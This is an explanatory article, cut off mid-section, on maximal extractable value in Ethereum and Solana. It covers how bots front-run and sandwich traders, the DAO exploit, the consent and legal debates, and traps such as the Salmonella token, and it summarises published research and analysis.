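# Trading bots in decentralised finance: exploits that the code allows and the designers did not intend

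## How blockchains order transactions, and what trading bots gain from it

Decentralised finance (DeFi) is trading, lending and similar business run by programs instead of firms. These programs, called smart contracts, are stored on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Smart contracts hold people's assets and run exactly as written whenever anyone calls them. Much of DeFi developed on Ethereum, a blockchain that started in 2015 and uses ether (ETH) as its currency.

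Anyone can call a smart contract, and the caller is often another program. Trading bots scan the blockchain for chances to profit and submit transactions within fractions of a second. EigenPhi, a data firm, estimated that this activity generated almost half of the volume on Ethereum's decentralised exchanges in 2022, about $328 billion out of $666 billion. The estimate is rough and comes from a social-media post. *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), a report by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, repeats it but qualifies it with "seemingly".

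Some of the bots' activity keeps the exchanges working, but they also take money from people who never notice. Occasionally, someone has taken millions through a move that the software accepted but its designers clearly never meant to allow. Courts have then had to decide whether the software's acceptance of the move has any legal significance.

### From wallet to block

*Transactions*, a page of Ethereum's developer documentation, uses the simplest case as its worked example, in which Bob sends Alice one ether. Bob's wallet software writes an instruction that names the recipient, the amount, the most he will pay in fees, and a serial number (the nonce) that counts the transactions from his account. The wallet signs the instruction with his private key, which proves that it came from him. A computer on the network (a node) passes the signed instruction to its neighbours, which pass it to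 theirs.

The instruction then waits in the mempool, the holding area for transactions not yet in a block. Anyone can read the public mempool and see what Bob is about to do. This hardly matters if he is sending a gift to Alice, but it matters a great deal if he is making a large purchase on an exchange.

Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots. For each slot, the protocol picks one validator, a participant who has staked funds as a security deposit, to propose the next block (*The lifecycle of a transaction*, from the developers' course Cyfrin Updraft). Bob's payment takes effect when a validator includes it in a block. Some minutes later the block becomes "finalized", after which only an attack costing many billions of dollars could alter it.

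Bob pays for the computing work, which Ethereum measures in units of gas. A plain transfer uses 21,000 units. In the documentation's example, the price per unit is a base fee of 190 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether), which the protocol sets from the preceding blocks, plus a tip of 10 gwei, which Bob chooses. Bob therefore pays 200 × 21,000 = 4.2 million gwei, or 0.0042 ether. The protocol destroys the base fee, 0.00399 ether, and the validator keeps the tip, 0.00021 ether. Because validators have a reason to prefer transactions with higher tips, ordinary users can buy priority by tipping more.

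### Valid in any order

Every node checks that each transaction's signature is genuine, that the sending account can pay, and that each account's transactions appear in order of their nonces. Nodes reject any block that fails these checks, but the checks do not determine the order of transactions from different accounts. Validators are not required to put the transactions with the highest tips first, though they usually do because it is profitable.

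Suppose a smart contract sells a token from a pool and raises the price after each sale. Carol and Dan ask for the same quantity within the same 12 seconds. Whoever trades first pays 100 ether, and the other pays 110. The block is valid whichever trade comes first, and no node will reject it. The Crypto Council for Innovation (2025), a trade body, describes blockchains as "generally agnostic" about order within a block.

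A stock exchange can order transactions by time of arrival because it has one queue. On a blockchain, transactions reach different nodes at different moments, and ESMA considers it virtually impossible for a decentralised system to give them timestamps that are both precise and safe from manipulation. Whoever assembles the block therefore chooses the order.

That choice is worth money. Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order. Mancino and Sevim (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the research, write it as a formula. Let s₀ be the state of the ledger before the block, A the set of pending transactions, and Σ(A) every possible ordering of every subset of A. Then

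MEV(s₀, A) = max profit(s₀, σ), over all σ in Σ(A).

In practice, the block's author can add its own transactions to A, and usually has to do so in order to collect. The formula gives an upper limit, and competition, delays and failed attempts keep actual earnings below it.

Most of the strategies use front-running, back-running or both. Front-running means placing a transaction ahead of a pending one. Back-running means placing a transaction directly after another to profit from the change that the other causes. Some front-running bots can profit from a trade without analysing it. According to *Maximal extractable value (MEV)*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, they copy any pending transaction that looks profitable, replace the sender's address with their own, test the copy on their own machine and, if it makes money, submit it with a higher fee.

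### "Flash Boys 2.0"

On 12 August 2014, a year before Ethereum launched, a trader posting on Reddit as pmcgoohan warned that the people who assemble blocks could see pending trades and insert their own before and after them. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's best-known founder, replied and acknowledged the concern, as Mancino and Sevim recount.

*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) measured bots' bids for priority in a block on Ethereum. The blockchain keeps no record of losing bids, so the team ran six modified nodes for nine months and logged bids as they crossed the network. The paper also coined the term "miner extractable value", at a time when miners competed to produce each Ethereum block by using computing power. "Maximal" replaced "miner" as Ethereum switched from miners to validators in September 2022.

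On 15 November 2018, for example, two bots competed for a trade on an exchange called TokenStore. Somebody had offered to buy Free Coin, an obscure token, at ten times the market rate, apparently because of a typing error. A bot could buy the token from a seller on the same exchange and sell it to this buyer for a profit of about 0.79 ether. A sender could replace a pending transaction by sending it again with a higher fee, so the bots repeatedly outbid each other, starting at about 25 gwei per unit of gas. One made 42 bids and the other 43, all within about 13 seconds.

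The miner accepted a bid of 134 gwei per unit of gas, which had arrived 4.9 seconds into the bidding. The winning bot paid 0.015 ether in fees and kept about 0.77 ether. The losing bot's transaction also went into the block but failed, and its operator still paid a smaller fee. Meanwhile, the bots kept bidding, and the winner's last offer was above 7,700 gwei. At that price, its trade would have cost about 0.87 ether in fees, more than the trade brought in.

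Daian and colleagues called these contests priority gas auctions. Over the months, they saw bots settle on raising bids by 12.5 per cent, the smallest increase that the common node software would relay. They modelled this as tacit cooperation, in which a bot that raises by more provokes a counterbid that wipes out the profit for both. Most opportunities drew only one bot, and the median winner kept 65 per cent of the takings. Total takings came to over $6 million, a deliberate lower bound, since the team counted only trades that gained in every asset they touched and only on a handful of exchanges. They also admitted to playing a part, as most of the profitable bots in their data had appeared shortly after they published a blog post in 2017 on how such bots could work.

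"Flash Boys 2.0", a 2019 paper, describes how arbitrage profits can threaten the ledger itself. Miners at the time earned 3 ether for each block, but one block in the paper's data contained a single arbitrage worth 101.6 ether, made possible by an error in an exchange's pricing formula. A miner who sees such a sum in a block that somebody else has already mined has a motive to mine a replacement block and take the sum. If enough miners do this, nobody can rely on the record of past payments. The paper calls this a time-bandit attack and gives the example of a token that rises from $1 to $3 on a day with $1 million of trading. Renting most of Ethereum's computing power for 24 hours would cost about $1.78 million. An attacker who used it to rewrite the day's transactions and become the buyer in every trade would gross $2 million, for a profit of about $220,000.

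This was a calculation based on assumed trading, and the paper reports no such attack. A search for collusion between bots and miners also found none. The rental price became irrelevant once mining ended, but the incentive remained, and ESMA still listed it among the risks to blockchain security in 2025.

### Searcher, builder, relay, validator

The bidding wars clogged the network and raised fees for everyone else. In 2020 Daian and two others founded Flashbots, a research organisation that moved the auction off the public network. Its current software, MEV-Boost, divides the work of making a block among four parties.

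A searcher runs bots that look for MEV. When a bot finds an opportunity, the searcher bundles the necessary transactions in the required order and attaches a sealed bid. A builder combines bundles from many searchers with other transactions to make the most profitable full block it can, then bids to have a validator propose it. The validator whose turn it is to propose a block takes the highest bid. A relay between the builder and the validator hides the block's contents until the validator has signed for it, because a validator who could read the block first could copy the searchers' trades and take their profit.

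Selling slots appeals to validators because even the smallest can do it without knowing anything about trading. Over 88 per cent of Ethereum's blocks are now produced this way, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Ethereum Glamsterdam Upgrade*. Competition makes searchers pass on most of their takings. *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* reports that in the busiest kinds of trade, a searcher may give up 90 per cent or more to get its transactions included.

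One weakness of this arrangement is that builders and validators have to trust the relays, because relays sit outside the protocol. Ethereum's developers intend to write the split between builders and validators into the protocol, but in late November 2026 they had a date for a test network and none for the live one, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026). Another weakness is that a couple of companies decide the order of most transactions, even though thousands of validators take turns proposing blocks. ESMA cites a press count in which two firms, Beaverbuild and Titan, built nearly nine in ten blocks in October 2024.

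### Useful and harmful extraction

Arbitrage is the oldest of the bots' trades. If a token costs less on one exchange than on another, a bot buys it on the first and sells it on the second, which brings the two prices closer together. Most decentralised exchanges are automated market makers, pools of tokens that set prices by a formula based on their own reserves, without reference to prices elsewhere. They depend on arbitrage to keep their prices in line with the market. *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* describes a searcher who turned 1,000 ether into 1,045 by exploiting a price gap between two such exchanges, Uniswap and Sushiswap.

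Liquidations are the other trade that has defenders. A lending contract has no way to judge whether a borrower will repay, so it requires collateral. For example, it might lend up to 30 per cent of the collateral's value. If the collateral then loses value and the loan exceeds that limit, anyone can pay off the debt and take collateral in return, plus a fee paid by the borrower. Searchers race to do this, and the lenders get their money back.

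The contract needs the price of the collateral to apply the limit, but smart contracts cannot look up outside data themselves. They rely on an oracle, a data feed that supplies asset prices. Hu and Ruan (2026), in *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses*, class oracles among the points where a protocol imports a claim from outside and changes balances based on it. The protocol changes the balances even if the claim is wrong.

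Both trades can take more capital than a bot's operator owns. A flash loan, which has no counterpart at a bank, can supply it. This is an unsecured loan that the borrower takes and repays within one blockchain transaction. A transaction can contain many steps, and it takes effect completely or not at all. If the borrower hasn't repaid by the end, the network undoes the whole transaction, including the loan, so the lender risks nothing by lending to a stranger. Flash loans let attackers, as well as honest arbitrageurs, borrow large sums for a moment. Hu and Ruan observe that the most damaging attackers of recent years often needed only an ordinary account, technical skill and flash-loaned capital.

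In a sandwich attack, a bot buys just before a victim's purchase and sells just after it, so the victim pays more. Ethereum's documentation describes arbitrage favourably but calls the result of sandwich attacks "unequivocally worse" for users.

The total amount of money involved is hard to estimate. Flashbots put the amount that reached validators between September 2022 and June 2024 at 526,207 ether, about $1.1 billion. ESMA points out that this figure includes ordinary tips and leaves out what searchers and builders kept. According to EigenPhi, arbitrage brought in an average of $20.2 million a month on Ethereum and sandwiching $16.8 million. If these figures are roughly right, arbitrage, the useful kind of trading, and sandwiching, the harmful kind, are similar in size.

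But technique alone does not separate them. The Free Coin trade of 2018 was arbitrage in form, but all of the profit came from somebody's typing error. One user posted a comment under the public address of a bot that specialised in such errors, writing "This was obviously a mistake transaction" and asking for the money back. ESMA proposes asking instead who had an advantage in information or power over whom, which seems a better test. ESMA also makes the general claim that MEV is a zero-sum game, but this is hard to reconcile with its own account of arbitrage and liquidation, because correcting a price or repaying a lender has some value to people outside the trade.

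### Three questions

People who argue about these trades often confuse three questions: whether the code allowed the move, whether the designers intended it, and whether it was lawful.

Code can allow an act that its designers did not intend and the law forbids. In the 1980s a man in Adelaide closed his bank account, kept the card, and used it to draw $200 from a cash machine that had lost its connection to the bank's records. The bank had programmed its machines to keep paying out when offline to anyone with a card and the right number, but it meant this feature for its customers, and he was no longer one. In *Kennison v Daire* (1986) the High Court of Australia upheld his conviction for larceny, and held that the way the bank had programmed the machine did not amount to consent. An act can also be lawful even though the designers did not intend it. A traveller who buys a return ticket because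 it is cheaper than a single, and throws away the second half, gets around the airline's pricing but commits no crime.

A blockchain rejects any move that its code forbids, so a move that succeeds was allowed by the code. Establishing what the designers intended takes evidence, such as documentation, public statements or the evident purpose of a rule. Whether a move is legal depends on the country and on facts that the code doesn't record, such as whether anyone lied or owed somebody a duty. Finance has long distinguished between a broker who trades ahead of a client's order, which abuses a confidence and often breaks the law, and a firm that reacts to public news faster than its rivals, which does neither, as Daian and colleagues note. Neither precedent quite fits a bot that exploits an order in the mempool, because the order is public but belongs to a particular person who is about to lose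 from its exposure. According to ESMA, the law had no definition of MEV as of 2025.

### The DAO and "code is law"

Some people in cryptocurrency hold that whatever a protocol's software permits is legitimate. Their slogan, "code is law", comes from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who made the weaker claim in 1999 that software can constrain people as effectively as statutes do. The cryptocurrency version faced its first major test in 2016.

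The DAO was an investment fund in the form of a smart contract on Ethereum. Thousands of people had put in ether then worth some $150 million and were to vote on how to invest it. The project's terms stated that its code took precedence over any plain-language description of it. On 17 June 2016 an attacker exploited the function that let members split off and leave with their share. The contract sent the money before it reduced the member's balance, so a program that called the function again each time a payment arrived could collect the same share repeatedly. The attacker drained about 3.6 million ether this way, roughly a third of the fund.

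The next day, someone claiming to be the attacker published an open letter. The writer said they had studied the code, found a feature that rewarded splitting with extra ether, and used it. They claimed rightful ownership of the ether under the terms that every investor had accepted, and argued that any attempt to take it back would be the real theft. Nobody has established who wrote the letter.

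The DAO's rules locked the drained ether for some weeks, which left time to debate a response. Most of those who ran Ethereum decided to change the software to move the ether to a new contract, from which the investors could withdraw what they had put in. Buterin announced on 20 July 2016 that this change, a "hard fork", was complete. A minority kept running the old software, saying they had joined a ledger that nobody could amend just because someone disliked the result. Their blockchain survives as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the ether.

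## Sandwich attacks on ordinary traders

The pricing formulas of decentralised exchanges are public, so a bot that detects a purchase waiting in the mempool can calculate in advance how much a sandwich attack would earn. The victim sees only that she received somewhat less than the quoted amount.

### A worked attack

The best-known pricing formula is the constant-product rule. A pool holds x units of one token and y units of another, and every trade must leave their product unchanged:

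x · y = k

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, a token that its issuer redeems for one dollar. The product of the two balances, k, is 2 billion, and the starting price is 2,000 USDC per ETH. A victim wants to spend 100,000 USDC on ETH. Her payment brings the pool's USDC to 2,100,000, so the pool must end up with 2 billion ÷ 2,100,000 = 952.38 ETH, and she receives the other 47.62. Even without an attacker, she pays an average of 2,100 USDC per ETH, because her own purchase makes ETH scarcer in the pool.

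Now a bot spends 50,000 USDC just before her. Ignoring fees, the pool goes through these states:

| Step | USDC in pool | ETH in pool | Who receives what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000,000 | 1,000.00 | |
| Bot spends 50,000 USDC | 2,050,000 | 975.61 | Bot: 24.39 ETH |
| Victim spends 100,000 USDC | 2,150,000 | 930.23 | Victim: 45.38 ETH |
| Bot sells 24.39 ETH | 2,095,070 | 954.62 | Bot: about 54,930 USDC |

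The bot makes about 4,930 USDC. The victim gets 2.24 ETH less than she would have without the attack, or 4.7 per cent less. The pool ends up with 2.24 more ETH and about 4,930 fewer USDC than it would have after an undisturbed purchase. Those two amounts are worth almost the same at the pool's closing price, so the pool's owners are left with roughly the same value and the bot's profit comes from the victim.

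### Fees, payment for position and the slippage tolerance

Many pools charge 0.3 per cent of whatever a trader puts in. Gogol, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *How to Serve Your Sandwich?*, give the rule with a fee φ. In the notation used here, a buyer who puts in Δy USDC receives

x(1 − φ)Δy ÷ (y + (1 − φ)Δy) ETH.

With a fee of φ = 0.003, the victim would receive 47.48 ETH without the attack and 45.25 ETH with it. The bot pays the fee twice, and its gain falls to about 4,600 USDC.

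The bot also has to pay for its place around the victim's trade, and this costs far more. Mizrach and Yoshida (2025), in *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering*, describe an attack on 10 May 2025 on a trader buying an obscure token called RATO with 0.83 ether. The bot bought first with 1.59 ether, so the victim received 157 million RATO instead of 167 million, nearly 6 per cent less. The bot's two trades brought in about $128, but EigenPhi put its costs at $124, mostly the fee on the closing sale, leaving the operator with $4.32.

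That split is typical. In October 2024, bots paid about $7.9 million in fees on the closing sales of 124,946 attacks, while EigenPhi estimates their net profit for the month at $337,279. The bots therefore kept about 4% of the two sums combined. At that rate, the bot in the worked example would keep less than $200 of its $4,600, and the rest would go to whoever built and proposed the block.

The victim's one defence within the transaction itself is her slippage tolerance, which sets the worst price she will accept. Her software turns it into a minimum amount that the contract must deliver. With a quote of 47.48 ETH and a tolerance of 1 per cent, the minimum is 47.01. If an attack would leave her with only 45.25, her transaction would fail and she would keep her USDC, minus the network fee. Without her purchase to raise the price further, the bot would lose about 290 USDC in pool fees by selling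 its ether back. Bots on Ethereum usually avoid this risk by submitting the trades as a bundle, which a builder includes whole or not at all, though others have found ways to exploit the bots' purchases.

A smaller attack still succeeds. If the bot spends about 10,300 USDC, the victim receives exactly her minimum of 47.01 ETH, and the bot gains about 980 USDC before paying for its position in the block. A tolerance of 0.1 per cent would cut that gain to about 100 USDC, but it would make her trade fail whenever other trades moved the price slightly against her.

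In a constant-product pool without fees, a bot always earns more by spending more. With 100,000 USDC, it would have made about 9,500 from the same victim. The victim's loss therefore usually depends on her tolerance, and a well-run bot gives her the worst price she has agreed to accept. A trader who sets no effective limit can lose almost the whole amount. In March 2025, according to Gogol and colleagues, a trader tried to exchange 220,000 USDC for USDT, another dollar token, and received about 5,000 because of a sandwich attack.

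### How many attacks Ethereum sees

In *Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest* (2021), an early large count of front-running attacks, Christof Ferreira Torres and colleagues searched 11 million Ethereum blocks covering five years. They found nearly 200,000 attacks with profits of $18.41 million, according to *Unpacking Maximum Extractable Value on Polygon* (Vostrikov, Madhwal and colleagues, 2025). The total covers three kinds of front-running, which Mancino and Sevim list as displacement, insertion and suppression. A displacing bot substitutes its own transaction for the victim's, an inserting bot places trades around the victim's, and a suppressing bot fills blocks to keep the victim's transaction out. Only insertion includes sandwich attacks, so the $18.41 million covers more than sandwich profits.

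Sandwiching later became routine. EigenPhi's data show an average of more than 4,400 attacks a day between October 2022 and September 2024, or about three for every five blocks.

Since then, the number of attacks through the public mempool has dropped. Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, counted 1,786,785 such attacks by 195 bots between July 2023 and June 2026. The average was about 1,600 a day, but the daily count fell sharply from late 2024. Data in *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) also show the start of this decline, with public transactions labelled as sandwich victims falling from 86,906 in November 2024 to 50,980 in December.

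One likely reason is that attackers can see fewer pending trades. A trader can avoid the public mempool by sending a transaction straight to builders through a private channel. In mid-2023 about 60 per cent of the exchange trades in Heimbach and colleagues' data passed through the public mempool, and by mid-2026 the share was below 20 per cent.

### Attacks on trades sent privately

Private channels do not stop every attack. Mancino and Rezzoli took transactions that the data service ZeroMEV had labelled as parts of sandwiches and checked them against an archive of the public mempool. They counted a victim's transaction as private if the archive had not recorded it before it entered a block. They also required the same sender to have traded before and after the victim within that block. They found 2,932 attacks on private trades and 117,581 on public ones in November and December 2024. The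 victims whose trades were private lost $409,237 in total, with a median loss of about $27, and their attackers made $293,786. One bot made about 65 per cent of the private front-runs.

Heimbach and colleagues found substantially fewer private attacks for those months and think that gaps in the archive explain part of the difference. A public transaction looks private if the archive did not record it. They excluded hours in which the archive held fewer than half the expected number of transactions, and checked the rest against Flashbots' internal records. They also counted only bots that specialised in private victims, which excludes public-mempool bots that occasionally catch a private trade. Some of the difference therefore comes from this narrower definition, but 2,932 is probably too high.

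After applying stricter rules, the researchers counted 30,607 attacks on private Ethereum trades over three years, all by seven bots. Six of the bots had worked in succession, each replacing the last within a week. The researchers removed the embedded data from the bots' compiled code, compared the remaining instructions in runs of three, and then compared the functions that each program offered. This placed all seven in one cluster. An account that had deployed contracts for six of the bots had also funded the account that deployed the seventh. One operator probably runs them all. The business is small, with a gross profit of $622,358, of which 59 per cent went on fees.

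How the operator learned of the trades is less certain. Builders can read private transactions, but the attacks were not clearly concentrated in any builder's blocks. A more plausible source is an order-flow auction, a service that shows private trades to searchers, who bid to back-run them and share the proceeds with the trader. About 63 per cent of the victims' transactions appear in the records of at least one such service.

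One of these services, MEV-Share, can hide a transaction's details and publishes a scrambled version of its identifier. Another, MEVBlocker, mixes real transactions with decoys. A searcher who watches both feeds can scramble MEVBlocker's identifiers in the same way and look for matches. Each match is a real transaction, and the searcher can combine what the two feeds reveal about it. A third service, Blink, shows the full transaction to approved searchers and relies on them not to misuse it. These records show what an attacker could have known, but Heimbach and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the information came from any particular service.

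The attacker seems to have worked with incomplete information. Bots in the public mempool typically place their trades immediately before and after the victim's. In the private attacks, the median gap was 58 transactions before the victim's trade and 131 after it, and many attacks stretched over more than one block, so other people's trades could interfere. Of the private attacks, 91.9 per cent made a trading gain, compared with 98.9 per cent of the public ones.

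Private trades also leak when a block arrives too late and drops out of the chain. By then its contents are already visible to the network, and its transactions have to wait for another block. The study found 2,576 attacks on trades exposed this way and could price 1,178 of them. When the trade had also reached the public mempool, many bots competed for it, attackers paid 76 per cent of their gross profit in fees, and the median attack earned its operator one cent. When the trade was visible only in a discarded block, attackers paid 11 per cent in fees and the median attack earned $37.

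*The Walls Have Ears* (2025) describes bots that exploit trades starting on one blockchain and finishing on another. The bots learn of such a trade before it reaches the second blockchain's mempool and take their positions early. Little profit is left by the time ordinary sandwich bots see the transaction. In the paper's data, the ordinary attacks earned $6,476, or 1.16 per cent of the profits.

### Solana and the layer-2 networks

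Most of the sandwich attacks that researchers have counted took place on Solana, a faster blockchain with no public mempool of its own. Solana sends each transaction only to the few validators due to produce the next blocks. Heimbach and colleagues still found 28.0 million attacks there in three years, by 8,631 bots that grossed $383.4 million and kept $345.2 million after fees.

Until March 2024, a company called Jito let searchers read transactions that it held for up to 200 milliseconds before passing them to the validators that used its software. Attacks reached about 125,000 a day just before Jito closed this feed. Validators depend on stake that others delegate to them. In June 2024, February 2025 and October 2025, organisations that delegate or direct stake cut off validators they had identified as helping sandwich bots.

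The attacks changed form in response. After the feed closed, 87 per cent of them still consisted of three adjacent transactions. By the final period, 1 per cent did, and nearly all the rest spanned several blocks. But the bots still made about 20,000 attacks a day. Victims were now concentrated among users of certain trading apps, especially Axiom, whose users made up 41 per cent of victims in the second quarter of 2025. The apps may be leaking trades, or their users may prefer thinly traded tokens that are easy to attack, but the data are not enough to tell which.

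A bot can sometimes predict trades instead of relying on a leak. On Base, a network connected to Ethereum, three wallets bought a new token more than 230 times, spending similar sums roughly every two minutes. A bot detected the pattern and placed its own trades in the neighbouring blocks, making $206 before network fees.

Base is one of Ethereum's layer-2 networks, which process trades cheaply and record the results on Ethereum. A single operator typically runs the queue of pending trades and keeps it hidden. Gogol and colleagues searched five of these networks for sandwich-like patterns between January and September 2025. They looked for an actor who traded in the same direction as somebody else just before them and in the opposite direction afterwards, all in the same pool and block. They found about 54,500 cases, almost 51,000 of them on Base.

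Most of these sandwich-like patterns were probably accidents, in which busy arbitrage bots happened to trade just before and after somebody else. A bot running a real sandwich sells about as much as it bought, but on Base the two amounts were within 10 per cent of each other in only 14 per cent of cases. Many of the accounts traded thousands of times a day, and the patterns were a tiny fraction of their activity. About 95 per cent of the patterns failed the paper's economic checks, and the median result was a loss on every network, from 44 cents on ZKsync to $2.23 on Base.

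Part of the paper's reasoning is doubtful, however. Its profit model implies that a bot earns most by spending half as much as its victim, and the paper treats departures from this ratio as a sign that no attack took place. The model also implies that a bot makes nothing if it spends as much as its victim, but in the worked example such a bot makes 9,500 USDC before fees. The bot in the RATO attack spent nearly twice as much as its victim. The paper's profit estimates are therefore unreliable and probably understate what a real attack would earn.

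The conclusion is better supported than the model, because Heimbach and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They counted attacks only by bots that had made at least 100 attacks, gained on at least 60 per cent of them and used at least a quarter of their trades for sandwiching. This left 239 attacks on Base over the same nine months, none of them contained in a single block. It left no attacks in three years on Arbitrum, another of the five networks.

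### Why the estimates differ

A small change in the detection rules can greatly change the totals. Heimbach and colleagues required sandwiching to make up at least 25 per cent of a bot's trades, then tested other thresholds. Lowering the requirement to 10 per cent raises the count for Ethereum's public mempool from 1.79 million attacks to 2.74 million, and raising it to 33 per cent cuts the count to 0.76 million. Most of that drop comes from excluding one bot, which made 985,291 of the attacks and used 29.3 per cent of its trades for them. Heimbach and colleagues say that the results are stable around their thresholds, which is true of private attacks on Ethereum but not of public ones or of Solana, where the count falls from 34.9 million to 15.6 million as the requirement rises from 10 to 60 per cent.

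Studies also measure different sums of money. EigenPhi's figure of $337,279 for October 2024 is the bots' net profit. Mizrach and Yoshida estimate that victims lost about $11.3 million that month, more than 30 times as much. They assumed a loss of 4,500 ether, the monthly average that Capponi and colleagues had estimated for May 2020 to September 2022. The bots' net profit and the fees on their closing sales add up to about $8.2 million, so the $11.3 million estimate is at least of the right order of magnitude.

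Mizrach and Yoshida also estimate the harm from reordering at nearly $7.2 million a month. This is the total in extra fees that all of that month's senders would have had to pay to secure a place in the first quarter of a block, even though they could not all have fit there. It is not an estimate of losses from sandwich attacks.

Researchers disagree on how much trading is private. Mizrach and Yoshida found just over 98 per cent of finalised transactions in their records of the public mempool. Mancino and Rezzoli, using a different archive, classed about 32 per cent of transactions in November 2024 as private, and 50 per cent in February 2025. Any count of private attacks depends on this classification.

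*No Place to Hide* reports bots' gross profit, which is the best current basis for estimating total losses because the fees that bots pay come out of what their victims lose. The figures for Solana, Ethereum's private trades, Tron and Base add up to about $385 million for the three years to June 2026, with Solana accounting for more than 99 per cent. This total excludes Ethereum's public mempool, where victims were losing roughly $8 million to $11 million a month in late 2024, before the number of attacks fell. All of these figures are rough, and the Solana total depends heavily on how the researchers distinguished sandwich bots from other busy traders.

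### Does a slippage tolerance amount to consent?

Defenders of sandwiching argue that the victim signed a transaction naming the minimum she would accept, and the contract delivered at least that much. They add that nobody lied to her, and that she could have set a tighter limit, split the order or sent it privately. They compare the slippage tolerance to a limit order on a stock exchange. A buyer who offers up to $105 for a share has no complaint if she pays $105, even if somebody else bought first and drove up the price.

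Critics reply that traders set a slippage tolerance so that a trade is not cancelled if the price moves slightly after they sign the transaction but before it enters a block. They argue that accepting the risk of a worse price does not mean agreeing to let somebody cause it and pocket the difference. If a man sends a courier to buy bread with a note allowing him to pay up to $5 in case the price has gone up, he has not agreed that a stranger may read the note, buy the loaves first at $4 and sell them to the courier at $5.

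The defenders are right that a looser tolerance makes the trader's order more likely to go through, but the bot does not add to that chance. In the worked example with a 1 per cent tolerance, the trade succeeds with or without the bot, and the bot only reduces what she receives from 47.48 ETH to 47.01 ETH.

Defenders can also say that the money supports the network, since most of it ends up with builders and validators. Mizrach and Yoshida estimate that fees from the bots' closing sales funded about 9.6 per cent of what builders paid validators in October 2024. Validators do benefit from this money, but that does not show that the victims agreed to provide it.

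The case for consent would be stronger if traders knowingly accepted sandwiching as a cost, but the evidence is ambiguous. Mancino and Rezzoli followed 36,205 users after their first recorded sandwich in the public mempool. Within 60 days, 37 per cent had used a private channel for the first time, and the figure was over 54 per cent among those attacked seven times. They may have learned from the attacks, but the study has no comparison group of traders who were never attacked, and private trading was growing quickly at the time. Those who switched had also lost about as much as those who did not. Many victims traded again on the same day, which could mean that they accepted the cost or that they never noticed it, in which case they can hardly have agreed to it.

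The argument from consent is weakest where traders tried to opt out. Jito offers a marker that bars any other transaction in a bundle from running ahead of the marked one. Since it became available, 21.5 million of Axiom's transactions have been sandwiched, and 98.5 per cent of those carried the marker, according to Heimbach and colleagues. The marker applies only to Jito's bundles, and most of the attacks appear to have taken another route, so the code allowed them. But it is hard to argue that traders consented to being front-run when their transactions carried a request not to be, even if many had merely kept the app's recommended setting.

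### The comparison with brokers

Mizrach and Yoshida recount that in 2004 US regulators fined all the major market-making firms on the New York Stock Exchange a total of more than $240 million for trading ahead of their customers. These firms, known as specialists, handled customers' orders and also traded for themselves. They had bought or sold for their own accounts while customers' orders to do the same were waiting. Some customers then got a worse price than the firm had, and others never got to trade.

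For the customer, this is much like a sandwich attack. But a specialist's job required him to put the customer first, whereas a sandwich bot has no relationship with the sender. Rules that punish a breach of duty are therefore hard to apply to the bot, although some market-abuse rules do not require a duty.

The bot's operator owes the victim no duty and so betrays nobody, but that doesn't make the trade useful or mean that the victim agreed to it. Specialists at least had a function in the market, and regulators punished those who abused it. The sandwich bot's trades have no evident purpose except to take money from the trader whose order falls between them.

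The comparison with brokers is closer when a trade is sent privately, because wallets, auction services and validators then receive the order from someone who expects them not to exploit it. The four order-flow auctions in *No Place to Hide* all reject bids to sandwich a trade, however high. An approved searcher who sandwiched a transaction from such a feed would, much like the specialists, have misused an order received on conditions. On Solana, the organisations that withdrew stake from validators treated help with sandwiching as a similar breach, and they could punish it without going to court.

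## Traps set for the trading bots, and the April 2023 attack through MEV-Boost

A sandwich bot commits its operator's money within seconds, often to buy a token the operator has never heard of. It follows fixed rules, so anyone who works them out can arrange a trade that makes the bot lose money. Each of the traps below exploited an assumption that the bot's programmer had not made it check.

### Bots that copy

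In *Ethereum is a Dark Forest*, Robinson and Konstantopoulos (2020), who both worked at the investment firm Paradigm, describe trying to rescue about $12,000 for a user of the exchange Uniswap. The user had put money into a Uniswap pool, received tokens representing a share of it, and then sent those tokens to the pool's own contract by mistake.

Dan Robinson realised that anyone could claim the money. Uniswap's pools have a function called "burn", which counts the receipts the pool holds, destroys them, and pays their share of the pool to any address the caller names. The money had been there for about eight hours without anybody noticing. But Robinson expected that as soon as he tried to collect it, a bot would copy his transaction and substitute its own address. Such bots can pick out even a single profitable call within a longer transaction.

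The rescuers therefore split the job between two contracts. One would call "burn", but only after the other had activated it. They planned to send two transactions for the same block, the first to activate the contract and the second to collect the funds. If a bot tested the second transaction alone, it would fail, leaving the bot nothing to copy.

Infura, the service the rescuers used to reach the network, rejected the second transaction because it looked certain to fail. After several attempts, they let it go into a later block. By then the switch was on, so the transaction would succeed if a bot tested it. Within seconds somebody else had called "burn" and taken the money. The rescuers had also restricted their contract to their own account, but this made no difference because the bot could call the pool directly.

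A copying bot depends on its author's assumption that a transaction which makes money for one sender will make money for another. That was true of Uniswap's pool, whose code treats all callers alike, but anyone can write a contract that treats them differently.

### Salmonella

In March 2021 a trader named Nathan Worsley set a trap for sandwich bots with a token called Salmonella. He especially wanted to catch the bots of Ethermine, a large group of miners that was placing its own sandwich trades in the blocks it mined.

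Tokens on Ethereum are smart contracts, and most follow a common standard that lists the functions a token must offer, such as transferring it. The standard does not guarantee what the code inside those functions does. The Salmonella token worked normally for its owner, but when anyone else traded it, the contract delivered only 10 per cent of the amount due and recorded a transfer of the full amount in its log.

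Worsley set up a pool of Salmonella tokens and ether, then placed an order to buy Salmonella with a loose slippage tolerance. He set the network fee slightly too low for the purchase to go through promptly, so it stayed in the mempool as bait, and he cancelled it whenever it was about to enter a block. A bot trying to sandwich his order would buy Salmonella first. If it was due 1,000 tokens, it received only 100, so its order to sell 1,000 failed and its ether stayed in Worsley's pool.

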